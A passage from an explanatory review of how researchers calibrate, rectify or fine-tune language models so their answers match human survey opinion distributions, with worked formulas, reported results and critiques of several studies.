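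EthosAgents was closer to the polls than Modular Pluralism for all seven models, and closer than the instruction for every model except Llama 3 8B. This counts against the view that community models supply missing perspectives, because personas invented by a general model worked better than models trained on real communities' text, at least on these questions. In four of the seven cases, though, the pretrained model on its own was closer to the polls than EthosAgents.

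On the moral scenarios, by contrast, Modular Pluralism came closer than EthosAgents for all seven models (with ChatGPT, for example, the distances were 0.214 and 0.242). Using a stronger model to write the comments didn't reliably help. When Zhong and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V3, the distance fell to 0.163 for ChatGPT but rose for five of the other six models.

They also reran part of the original Modular Pluralism evaluation with Llama 2 13B. On the first 1,000 distributional cases, EthosAgents scored 0.38 and Modular Pluralism scored 0.56. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues had reported an average of 0.286 for the post-trained version of the same model on GlobalOpinionQA. A gap that large suggests the two studies measured slightly different things, so the rerun is weak evidence about how the systems compare outside health.

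An example in the paper's appendix shows the main weakness of the approach. The question is how big a problem HIV/AIDS and other infectious diseases are. The six personas include a public health official, a civil liberties advocate, a faith leader and an environmental philosopher. Their reasons range from the sanctity of life to healthcare budgets, but all six comments give the same answer, "very big problem". Averaging six answers based on these comments can't recover the views of people who think the problem is smaller, except to the extent that the large model's answers differ from the comments.

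The personas represent differences in moral reasoning, and people with different reasons often give the same answer to a poll. A user also has no basis for setting the population weights in the formula, because nobody knows, for example, what share of Kenyans reason like deep ecologists. Drawing the personas from a census or survey would supply the weights, but the result would be much the same as silicon sampling.

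### Comparisons still missing

All the results for closed models in these studies come from GPT-3.5 and its relatives. None of the studies asked the same closed model to state the percentages directly, which takes one call and no community models. The closest test was by Suh and colleagues, who asked four pretrained models with published weights to write out a distribution after five real examples. The scores on OpinionQA ranged from 0.166 to 0.186, about the same as a uniform guess. These scores are weak evidence about current closed models, which are much better at following such a request.

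On this evidence, community models make the most sense for a group whose views the closed model doesn't reproduce and whose writing the user can collect, such as the members of a professional association or the speakers of a minority language. Even then, the user would need some real answers from the group to check whether the community model represents it, and they could use those answers to correct the closed model's estimates directly.

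## The case for correcting the output with human survey answers

Some researchers accept that a closed model's estimates of human opinion are wrong, but consider them useful if the error can be measured. They use a small number of real survey answers to measure the error, then adjust for it. The adjustment happens after the model has replied, so it doesn't require access to the weights.

The available corrections differ mainly in the human data they use. Temperature scaling and calibration fit a general rule to existing survey results and apply it to new questions, while rectification needs human answers to the new question itself.

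### Temperature scaling

The temperature setting described earlier controls how a model samples its answers. A researcher can also apply the same formula afterwards, to shares the model has already given:

q̃ₖ = qₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T)

Here qₖ is the model's share for answer k and q̃ₖ is the corrected share. To choose T, the researcher tries different values on questions with known human answers and keeps the one that brings the corrected shares closest to the human shares.

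The formula works equally well on stated percentages as on token probabilities, the usual input, because it only needs a set of shares. Suppose a model's output gives 70, 20 and 10% for the three positions on car-free streets, and the real shares are 50, 30 and 20%. With T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each share and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which gives 52, 28 and 20%. The total variation distance from the real shares falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

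Temperature leaves the order of the options unchanged, as it does in sampling, because the ratio of two corrected shares is (qᵢ/qⱼ)^(1/T), which is above 1 exactly when qᵢ is larger than qⱼ. If the model had stated 20, 70 and 10%, with the top two answers swapped, no temperature would bring it closer than 0.17. Reaching 0.17 would require raising T until every option had a third, which is the uniform guess. An answer that the model puts at zero also stays at zero.

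Bang and colleagues used a version with a second constant, which raises or lowers the probability of options such as "don't know". They fitted both constants on six survey programmes and tested them on a seventh. For three small models with published weights, the raw token probabilities were worth 1.3 to 3.9 respondents, less than a uniform guess, which was worth 4.4. Rescaling raised them to between 6.2 and 7.1. The same procedure barely changed the stated percentages of the GPT and Claude models, with GPT-6 Luna rising from 9.6 to 10.2 respondents and Claude Fable 5.2 falling from 23.2 to 21.7.

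The small models' token probabilities were consistently overconfident, so a single value of T could correct them. The larger models' stated percentages are presumably too spread out on some questions and too concentrated on others, so no single value of T would work for all of them.

### Calibration by regression

Kambhatla and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a regression that estimates how a model's answer shares relate to those of human respondents. They asked 15 models 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey of attitudes to science and health in more than 140 countries. They obtained each model's distribution in three ways: asking it to state percentages, giving it the same prompt five times, and giving it five rewordings of the prompt once each. They then fitted a separate regression for each of the 270 combinations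 of survey, model, method and prompt type.

Their own example is a question about how much people trust doctors and nurses. The last row of the table shows the result of applying a straight-line rule to that question.

| | A lot | Some | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| People | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Model after a straight-line rule | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

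The method splits the two distributions into four pairs: (0.60, 0.25), (0.20, 0.50), (0.20, 0.10) and (0, 0.15). The regression learns to predict the second number in each pair from the first alone, without using the question or which option the pair came from. The least-squares line through these four pairs is 0.224 + 0.105 × the model's share, which gives the last row.

The rule predicts each option separately, so the results need not add up to 1. The final step therefore divides each result by their total. Kambhatla and colleagues illustrate this step with outputs of 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which total 1.2 and become 0.25, 0.58, 0.08 and 0.08. These shares are much closer to the human answers, but the rule they describe couldn't produce them, because the model gave "some" and "not much" the same share and the rule must give equal shares the same correction. The straight line reduces the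 total variation distance from 0.45 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a uniform guess.

The reported gains are large. Calibration improved the match in 94.8% of settings, and the average gain was 16.3%. Where it made the match worse, the original score was usually high and the average loss was 4.1%. Training the regression on one to ten human distributions usually worked about as well as using the full training set. Averaged over the models, the gains were about 4 to 8 points out of 100 for stated percentages and 12 to 21 points for sampled answers. The sampled answers had far more room to improve because five samples can only give shares in steps of 20% and chat models tend to repeat the same answer.

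Calibration raised scores for between 68 and 78% of groups, depending on the survey, but lowered them for some others. For stated percentages in the Wellcome survey, averaged over five models, the score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. Llama 3.2 90B matched Northern Europe very well before calibration, scoring 94.7, but its score fell to 84.8 afterwards. Few of these differences were statistically significant, because the test set contained only four to six examples for each group.

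### Why so many scores are 80.3

On the World Values Survey, 25 of the 44 calibrated scores for prompts that name no group are exactly 80.3. The scores of the models that share this result varied before calibration. Mistral Large's stated percentages scored 72.8, Claude 3's scored 74.1, and a pretrained OLMo model's scored 84.5, so calibration made OLMo's score worse.

The scores for individual groups match as well. After calibration, the stated percentages of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large all score 81.6 for people aged 16 to 24, 77.9 for people over 65 and 86.0 for Hindus. Such exact agreement is very unlikely unless the regression has stopped using the models' answers. A regression that ignores those answers predicts the same number for every option, so every option gets an equal share once the numbers are divided by their total. So 80.3 is probably the score of a uniform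 guess on the test questions.

Scores of 88.4 on OpinionQA and 81.8 on the Wellcome survey recur in the same way. Both also appear repeatedly in a separate test where Kambhatla and colleagues trained the regression only on the other two surveys. Predicting equal shares for every answer would give the same score whatever the training data, whereas a rule learned from that data would normally change with it.

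The choice of regressions makes this outcome likely. The researchers tried random forests and two kinds of penalised linear regression, ridge and lasso, with penalties from 0.1 to 200. Standard lasso with one input sets the slope to exactly zero, and so predicts the same share for every answer, whenever the covariance between input and output is below the penalty. Even a model that perfectly reproduced human shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10% would have a covariance of only about 0.04, so the slope would be zero at every penalty they tried unless they had rescaled the shares first. The paper doesn't report which regression won in each setting, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It would also explain why one to ten examples are enough, since predicting equal shares requires almost no information from the examples.

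Kambhatla and colleagues report no constant baseline, such as a uniform guess. If the recurring scores are those of a uniform guess, they can serve as that baseline. The next table gives averages over the models for prompts that name no group. The sampled answers come from five runs of the same prompt.

| Survey | Recurring score | Stated, before | Stated, after | Sampled, before | Sampled, after |
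|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 81.8 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 67.4 | 83.4 |
| OpinionQA | 88.4 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 75.1 | 88.6 |
| World Values Survey | 80.3 | 77.7 | 81.8 | 60.4 | 80.9 |

On this reading, calibrated samples beat a uniform guess by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, so nearly all of their improvement came from flattening. Calibrated percentages did clearly better than a uniform guess on the Wellcome survey, slightly better on the World Values Survey and worse on OpinionQA. The newest Claude 3.5 model's output already contained real information about American opinion, and calibration left its OpinionQA score unchanged at 91.7.

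A tougher baseline is the average human distribution on other questions with the same answer options. A user who has enough human data to train a regression can usually compute this too. In the study by Bang and colleagues, this baseline was worth 8.1 respondents on older questions, more than any of the five models with published weights. A calibration method that can't beat it gains nothing from using the language model.

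Bang and colleagues also tested corrections on a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. Putting half of a weekly poll in the prompt had raised the worth of the model's estimates from 31 respondents to 54. When they used the same half to correct the estimates instead, a learned rule trained on about 200 other questions reached only 34, and the best of several arithmetic corrections reached 38. The learned rule was worth only 9 without the model's estimates, so the model supplied most of the information here. With a strong model, human data seems to help more in the prompt than in a later correction. Kambhatla and colleagues found calibration more consistent than examples in the prompt, but their models were much weaker and their examples came from a random sample of the training questions.

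### Rectification with real answers to the same question

A rule learned from old surveys can't detect an error that is specific to a new question. If a model lacks information about a recent police scandal, its estimate of trust in the police will be wrong in a way that no earlier survey could reveal. In rectification, researchers address this by asking a small sample of people the new question.

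The standard version is called prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, derive it for an average. A researcher has n people who answered the question, and a much larger file of N people, such as census records, that lists their traits but not their answers. The model predicts an answer f(X) for everyone in both sets from their traits X. The average prediction over the large file is precise but possibly biased. The small sample shows how biased, because the researcher can compare each person's real answer Y with the prediction for that person. Adding the average error to the average prediction gives

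μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

where X̃ⱼ are the traits of people in the large file. The expected value of the first term is E[f(X)], and that of the second is E[Y] − E[f(X)]. They add up to E[Y], the true average, however biased the model is. This holds if both sets represent the same population and the model did not learn from the answers in the sample.

Suppose the model's predictions for the whole population average 3.8 on a five-point scale. Answers from a sample of real people average 3.2, and the model's predictions for the same people average 3.7. The model is 0.5 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3.

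Writing the same sum as 3.2 + (3.8 − 3.7) shows what the model contributes. Its average prediction is lower for the sample than for the population, which suggests that the sample happens to contain too many people of the kinds who give low answers. The correction raises the human average by 0.1. Adding two points to every prediction would give the same result, because the model's overall level cancels out.

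To estimate answer shares, the researcher codes each option as 1 for people who chose it and 0 for everyone else, then applies the formula to each option in turn:

p̂ₖ = qₖ + (hₖ − sₖ)

Here qₖ is the model's share for the population, hₖ is the share in the human sample and sₖ is the model's share for that sample. The following example, about car-free streets, is invented.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep as is |
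|---|---|---|---|
| Model, whole population | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Human sample | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Model, same sample | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Corrected estimate | 54% | 25% | 21% |

The corrected shares always add up to 100%, but the share for a rare answer can be negative. If the model predicts that 1% of the population and 5% of the sample will choose an option, and 2% of the sample actually chose it, the formula returns −2%. Setting such a share to zero and rescaling the others is reasonable but brings back a little bias.

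Rectification also needs predictions that differ between people. If a model gives only one distribution for the whole population, its prediction is the same for everybody, so qₖ equals sₖ and the formula returns the human sample unchanged. A user who prefers stated percentages can ask for them by age, party or region and assign each person their group's figures.

### How much precision the model adds

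When the file of traits is very large, the variance of the corrected average is about Var(Y − f(X))/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the human sample alone. The model helps if its errors vary less than the answers do. For well-scaled predictions that explain a proportion R² of the variation between people, Wei and Zhu express the gain as an effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ n / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.10 makes 100 respondents as informative as 111, and an R² of 0.20 makes them as informative as 125. Making them as informative as 200 would take an R² of 0.50, which is far higher than is usually possible when predicting opinions from demographic traits.

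Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than one based on the human sample alone. To prevent this, researchers multiply every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1. The estimate becomes the human average plus λ times the model's adjustment, so in the earlier example λ = 0.3 gives 3.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 3.23. With a very large file of traits, the best λ is Cov(Y, f(X))/Var(f(X)), the slope from a regression of real answers on predictions. When the predictions are unrelated to the answers, this slope is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

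Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on three survey questions. One, from a US health survey, asked what people had eaten in the past day, and the target was their average calorie intake. The other two came from Pew's American Trends Panel. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked them to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The models were GPT-4o mini and three small ones with published weights. The researchers simulated answers from demographic traits alone, from personas based on each person's earlier answers, and from models fine-tuned either on earlier waves of the same survey or on a separate collection of Pew results. They then corrected the estimates with answers from 100 real respondents.

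| Source of simulated answers | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Personas | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier waves | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other Pew data | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The errors are percentages of the true average. The paper gives a range of 24 to 86% for simulation alone, but the 24% comes from a baseline without a language model. That baseline used random answers for the Pew questions and the previous day's diet for the health survey. After the tuned correction, three of the four methods had an average error below 5%.

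The last column matters more for deciding whether to use a model at all. Averaged over the models, the highest gain on any one question was 14%, for personas on the diet question. GPT-4o mini, the only closed model, reached 22% there but gained just 1 to 8% on the two opinion questions, equivalent to adding 1 to 8 interviews to a survey of 100 people.

Almost all of the accuracy therefore came from the 100 people. The tuned values of λ averaged about 0.15 on the diet question, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court, so the procedure gave the models' predictions little weight. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and used the predictions in full, the average error was 7 to 19%, and the 100 respondents were only as informative as 57 to 68 would have been without the predictions.

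The results table doesn't include the error of the human sample alone, but a rough calculation suggests it would be close to the corrected figures. If answers to the question about living standards have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the average of 100 people's answers has a standard error of 0.12, or nearly 4% of the true average of 3.16. That average is also an odd target, because the coding counts "not sure" as 6, one step beyond "much worse". Using the formula for shares would have kept "not sure" as a separate answer.

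Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains on a much wider range of questions. They studied 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and a national health survey, with census data as the large file. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size by about 7 to 12% when estimating averages. Language models gave smaller gains, and estimates of opinions generally improved less than estimates of health outcomes.

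### Fine-tune the model or correct the estimate

If the provider offers fine-tuning, a user could instead use the human answers to fine-tune the model. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 responses to the diet question between fine-tuning a model and correcting its estimates. The two sets must be separate, because a model trained on someone's answer will look more accurate on that person than it is. The error was lowest when 20% of the responses went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning made the estimates more efficient on average, but increased the error and made the gain less certain. The researchers recommend keeping 60 to 80% for correction.

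The diet question was a favourable case for fine-tuning because the earlier wave had asked exactly the same question. Before any correction, the fine-tuned models were only 7% off on diet, about the same as repeating the previous day's figures. They were 34% and 63% off on the two Pew questions, which were new.

### Averaging the model with a small sample

Rectification gets little from a model that is good at estimating a population's shares but poor at distinguishing between individuals, which is a fair description of the strongest closed models. Bang and colleagues suggest a simpler method for such a model, which is to count its stated distribution as a number of extra respondents. If n real people give shares x̄ and a model worth r respondents states shares c, the combined estimate is

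(n·x̄ + r·c) / (n + r)

If 46% of 100 residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets and a model worth 23 respondents puts it at 60%, the combined estimate is (100 × 46% + 23 × 60%) / 123, or about 49%. Over many questions, combining n respondents with a model worth r respondents is as good as surveying n + r people. The weight given to the model doesn't have to be exact. Any weight up to 2r improves on the human sample on average, and a weight of 3r adds at most 12.5% to the squared error. Bang and colleagues estimated r from other surveys and tested all sixteen models on eight sets of questions. The combination beat the human sample every time, whether the sample had 5, 20 or 100 respondents.

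Averaging suits small samples and rectification suits large ones, because averaging adds the equivalent of a fixed number of respondents, while rectification adds a percentage of the sample. Suppose the model is worth 23 respondents and rectification has an R² of 0.10. With 20 respondents, averaging adds 23 and rectification adds about two. With 1,000 respondents, averaging still adds 23, but rectification adds about 111. The two methods add the same number when the sample has around 200 respondents.

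However, averaging does not protect against bias on a particular question. If the model is badly wrong about car-free streets, the combined estimate moves towards the error, and nothing in the formula reveals it. Rectification keeps the estimate centred on the truth whatever the model predicts, so it is safer for publishing a figure with a margin of error.

### How many simulated answers to count

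Simulated respondents cost so little that users may be tempted to generate thousands of them and report a tiny margin of error. The usual formula for that margin accounts for sampling noise but not for the model's bias.

Suppose 50% of people support a policy, but 60% of a model's simulated respondents do. With 50 simulated answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 46 to 74%, which contains the true figure. With 1,000, the interval is 57 to 63%, which is narrower but excludes the true figure. The interval stops containing the true figure at about 92 answers.

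*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for choosing how many simulated answers to count, so that the resulting intervals contain the true human figure at the intended rate, averaged over questions. The method works with any language model, because a worse model gets a smaller number and therefore wider intervals. The number also measures how far the model is from the population. For example, a model that supports only 15 simulated answers is a poor substitute for a survey, even if a user generates thousands.

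Bang and colleagues applied a simplified version of this calculation to their sixteen models. The cautious form gave worths that were, at the median, 0.57 times those they had calculated from squared error, and it ranked the models in nearly the same order. They also treated Claude Fable 5.2's estimates as if they came from a random sample of 23 people. The resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the published shares, so this simple rule gives reliable margins of error on average. As with the method of Huang and colleagues, the guarantee covers a collection of questions, and the interval for any single question can still be far off.

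### The replies stay the same

Each of these methods corrects the user's estimate but leaves the model's own answers biased, which Krsteski and colleagues list as a limitation. In the car-free streets example, the corrected estimate for keeping the streets as they are is 21%, but the simulated residents still choose that answer only 5% of the time. A user who asks them follow-up questions will hear far too little from opponents of the plan. For that purpose, Krsteski and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on all the human answers.

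A correction for the whole population can also make a subgroup's estimate worse. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted everyone's predicted calorie intake by the same amount, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The estimates for the other five subgroups improved. Correcting each group separately would avoid this problem, but every group would then need its own human sample.

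## The case that matching requires training the model

Correcting an estimate leaves the model unchanged, so some researchers argue that a good match requires training. Suh and colleagues reason that a prompt changes the information a fixed model receives, whereas training changes how the model uses that information. Telling a model that a respondent lives in the South won't help much if the model hasn't learned how Southerners' answers differ from other people's, or can't turn what it has learned into the right answer frequencies.

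Survey results are also unusually good material for this kind of training. They report what share of a named group gave each answer, which ordinary text rarely does, and polling organisations weight their respondents to represent the population. Each share, including those for unpopular answers, gives the model a training target, so it can learn how much the members of a group disagree.

### How the training works

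Suh and colleagues give the model a question and a group, read its token probabilities for the answer letters, and compare them with the group's real shares. They measure the error with the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence:

L = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the group that chose answer k, and qₖ is the model's probability for that answer. Because the human share weights each term, the loss grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose.

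Suppose residents split 50, 30 and 20% among three answers to a question about car-free streets. A model that assigns those answers 98, 1 and 1% has a loss of 1.28 (with natural logarithms), while a uniform guess has a loss of only 0.07. If the model moves to 100, 0 and 0%, its loss becomes infinite. The reverse divergence swaps p and q, so the model's probabilities weight the terms. It penalizes the model much less, at 0.60 before the change and 0.69 after it, because an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the total.

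Training changes the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of answer k is qₖ − pₖ. For the model that gives 98, 1 and 1%, training lowers the first score in proportion to 0.48 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.29 and 0.19. The slopes reach zero once the shares match. This is essentially the pretraining objective described earlier, with survey shares as the target.

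### SubPOP

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions. For training, they used 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups, such as Hispanic respondents, Republicans and people without a high school diploma. This gave about 70,000 examples, each pairing a group with the shares of its answers to one question. They tested the models on OpinionQA, which comes from other waves of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

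The researchers trained four pretrained models with published weights using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. The table compares the trained models' Wasserstein distances with those of the same models before training, using the best of four prompts. A uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Resampling the human respondents gives lower bounds of 0.031 and 0.033.

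| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Training reduced the distance between the models' answers and the survey results by roughly a third to two fifths on both surveys. On OpinionQA, Llama 3 70B covered 27% of the distance between a uniform guess and the human floor with its best prompt, and 57% after training. The smallest model, once trained, was clearly closer to the survey results than the largest model was with any prompt.

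The improvement also extended to groups that were not in the training data. Training Llama 2 7B closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor for the 22 training groups, and 43% for other groups. It closed about 45% for the four age groups, although no training example mentioned age. The gains were smallest for people who listed their race as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

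A test by Suh and colleagues supports the claim that training changed how the model used a group's name, rather than only teaching it what American survey answers generally look like. They compared the real answers of each education group with the model's predictions for every education group. Among people, answers differ more between groups that are further apart in education. The trained model reproduced this pattern, even though its training included only two of the six education levels, while the untrained model did not.

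The gains varied by topic. On questions about trust in science, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.159 to 0.053, but on questions about guns it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145. The training data included a Pew wave on COVID, scientists and religion, but none mainly about guns.

More training data would improve the match, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate from this trend and estimate that Mistral 7B would reach 0.07 with 25 times as much data. Getting that data from new questions alone would take about 80,000 questions. The American Trends Panel would need more than 60 years to supply them at the rate it supplied usable questions for SubPOP.

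Training also largely reversed the narrowing caused by post-training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B started at 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than a uniform guess, and ended at 0.109, almost level with the pretrained version. It did less well on the General Social Survey, where it reached 0.148 compared with the pretrained version's 0.121.

### No test against the best closed models

These results don't show that training beats prompting a strong closed model. The table covers prompting only for open models that had only been pretrained, and the only prompted closed model in the paper's appendices is the GPT-3.5 model inside Modular Pluralism.

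Bang and colleagues also tested a uniform guess, which allows a very rough comparison. The best SubPOP model's distance on OpinionQA was 53% of the uniform guess's. On Bang and colleagues' older questions, Claude Fable 5.2, which the user had not trained on surveys, had a typical error about 44% of the uniform guess's. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna's was about 68%. The questions, populations and measures all differ, so the order could easily change in a direct test. But these figures are not evidence that small models trained on surveys have overtaken the strongest closed ones.

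*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Kolluri and colleagues trained two small open models on 2.9 million responses from social science experiments. On new experiments, the trained models' prediction errors were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's. A small trained model can therefore outperform a much larger one without that training, although GPT-4o is now several generations old and the task was predicting responses to experiments, not polls.

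### Training across countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the same loss to the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models on 150 questions in 46 countries, and all seven improved when tested on other countries and on questions about politics.

The control experiments help show what the models learned. The next table gives scores for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, averaged over the relevant test sets. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a higher score means a closer match.

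| Method | New countries, familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, untrained | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Stated percentages, untrained | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Trained, but given a random country's name | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Trained, given the right country's name | 0.89 | 0.78 |

On new questions, asking the untrained model for percentages produced about four fifths of the improvement that training did. The paper describes stated percentages as less effective than token probabilities. That was true of the pretrained version of this model, but stated percentages were more effective for the chat version. A researcher who compared training only with the chat model's token probabilities would greatly overestimate the need for training.

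The trained model also did nearly as well on new questions when the prompt named a random country instead of the correct one, so it had mostly learned how people in general tend to answer survey questions. The country's name mattered more on questions for which the model had already seen other countries' answers.

If a question has already been asked in other countries, a user could also average the published results. Cao and colleagues report a score of about 0.51 for this baseline, which looks too low. Their trained model scored 0.83 on the same questions when given the wrong country, and an average of 46 countries should not do much worse. It is therefore unclear from the paper how much training adds for such questions.

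The gains from training carried over to another survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, where the same Llama model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77 for one set of countries and from 0.61 to 0.76 for another. But the predictions of all the models, trained or not, varied less between countries than people's answers do, and Cao and colleagues advise against using such simulations in place of surveys for now.

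### A single temperature and some side effects

Jo compared training with one of the simplest corrections, which is to set one temperature for all questions. Jo used the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards, and 1,506 OpinionQA questions, 70% of them for training. The untrained model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.22. Setting one temperature reduced this to 0.17, and training reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

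More than half of the improvement therefore came from flattening the model's answers, which requires token probabilities but no training. The rest probably required changing how the model ranked some answers or adjusting its answers differently from question to question. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, slightly better than training, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance.

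Jo split the questions at random, so the test set probably includes questions similar to those used in training. A separate experiment, with additional Pew data, trained the model on one topic and tested it on others. The match improved for nearly every pair of topics, and some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or on COVID.

Training had side effects, which depended on the data. The model trained on opinion questions became less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its free-form replies did not noticeably change. Jo also trained a model on data from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to questions. That model's general knowledge improved, but its creative writing got worse. It cut off about a third of its short stories early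 and often told jokes without the punchline.

These problems matter little for a trained model used only to predict survey results, but they matter more for a general assistant whose ordinary replies are meant to match a population's views.

Training on a few groups can also shift errors to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained a Polish model, Bielik-11B, on the five demographic profiles it matched worst. This took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, reduced the measured misalignment by 16.8% and improved the match for all five. The worst-matched profiles were all of elderly Americans before training and all of elderly Chinese people afterwards. SubPOP's gains were more even, which Suh and colleagues attribute to training on equal amounts of data from each group.

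### Learning from 74 people

SubPOP needed thousands of published questions, but Choi and colleagues tested what is possible with a small pilot survey. They used data from May 2020, when 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They treated the answers of 74 people as the pilot and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392 from their demographic traits, attitudes and sources of information.

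They compared prompting, rectification and two ways of training Qwen3-8B. One trained the model to write each answer as text. The other added a small classification layer that converts the model's internal state directly into a probability for each answer. The next table shows how well each method predicted discernment, a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The distance compares the spread of predicted and real scores across people (lower is better), and the correlation shows how well the method ranked individuals (higher is better).

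| Method | Wasserstein distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Training, written answers | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Training, classification layer | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Training with the classification layer gave the best result in both columns, while training on written answers did worse than most of the prompts. Putting five people's answers in the prompt gave a distance close to the best, and the 95% intervals for the two methods overlap slightly. Each trained model also comes from a single run, so the ranking is tentative.

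Rectification corrects averages and doesn't predict individuals, so it isn't in the table. For the false claims, whose true average rating was 2.04, all four corrected prompts gave 2.11 or 2.12, and the best trained model gave 2.01. The corrected averages were closer for the true claims. The four prompts' averages were far apart before correction, so their near agreement afterward suggests that the estimates came mostly from the 74 people. Krsteski and colleagues, working with a fixed number of human answers, found it better to use most of them for correction than for training.

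The best model's distance was 0.17 overall, but 0.27 for conservatives, 0.22 for independents and 0.31 for liberals. Some of the errors within groups cancel out in the total, as in the earlier example of two parties. The model also reproduced the relationships between discernment and other traits much less accurately among conservatives than in the full sample.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that closed frontier models might narrow the gap between prompting and training. Other researchers are trying to get more from limited survey data. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) adds a training stage that compares subgroups differing in one trait, so the model learns how answers change with it. According to Choi and colleagues, this reduces the real data needed by 53 to 69%.

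### Training through the provider

Some users can instead train a closed model through its provider, usually with example replies, pairs of better and worse replies, or reinforcement learning. None of these methods lets them apply a loss directly to the probabilities of the answer options, which is what Suh and colleagues did.

With supervised training, a simple way around this is for the customer to upload the same question many times, with the answers in the proportions that people gave them. For car-free streets, 50 copies could be answered "expand broadly", 30 "expand with exemptions" and 20 "keep as is". The average loss over these copies is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, which differs from the forward divergence only by a constant, so the same model minimises both.

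Suh and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. The distance on OpinionQA was 0.107 with 100 copies of each question and 0.110 with 50, compared with 0.106 when they trained on the shares directly. Training only on each group's most common answer gave 0.163, barely better than prompting. The main disadvantage is that copying all of SubPOP 100 times would produce about 7 million examples.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to improving the percentages a model states than the mix of single answers it gives. The model writes a distribution and gets a higher score the closer that distribution is to the survey result. Scoring single answers is riskier, because that kind of reward pushes chat models towards one answer. The customer would have to choose the scores carefully to get the right share of each answer.

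All the trained models described in this section have published weights, so it is unclear how well these methods work on a closed model. Among the open models, copied answers worked almost perfectly in SubPOP, but training on written answers did badly in the COVID-19 study, which had far fewer respondents and used a different model.

OpenAI will end new fine-tuning jobs and retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027, which leaves little time to run the missing experiment there. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised training and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Google still offers fine-tuning, so the experiment is more practical there.

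### Pairing a trained open model with a closed one

Researchers who work without access to the weights also reply that one model can predict the distribution while another writes the answers. A user could train a small open model on survey data, have it predict the share of people who would choose each answer to a new question, and give those shares to the closed model.
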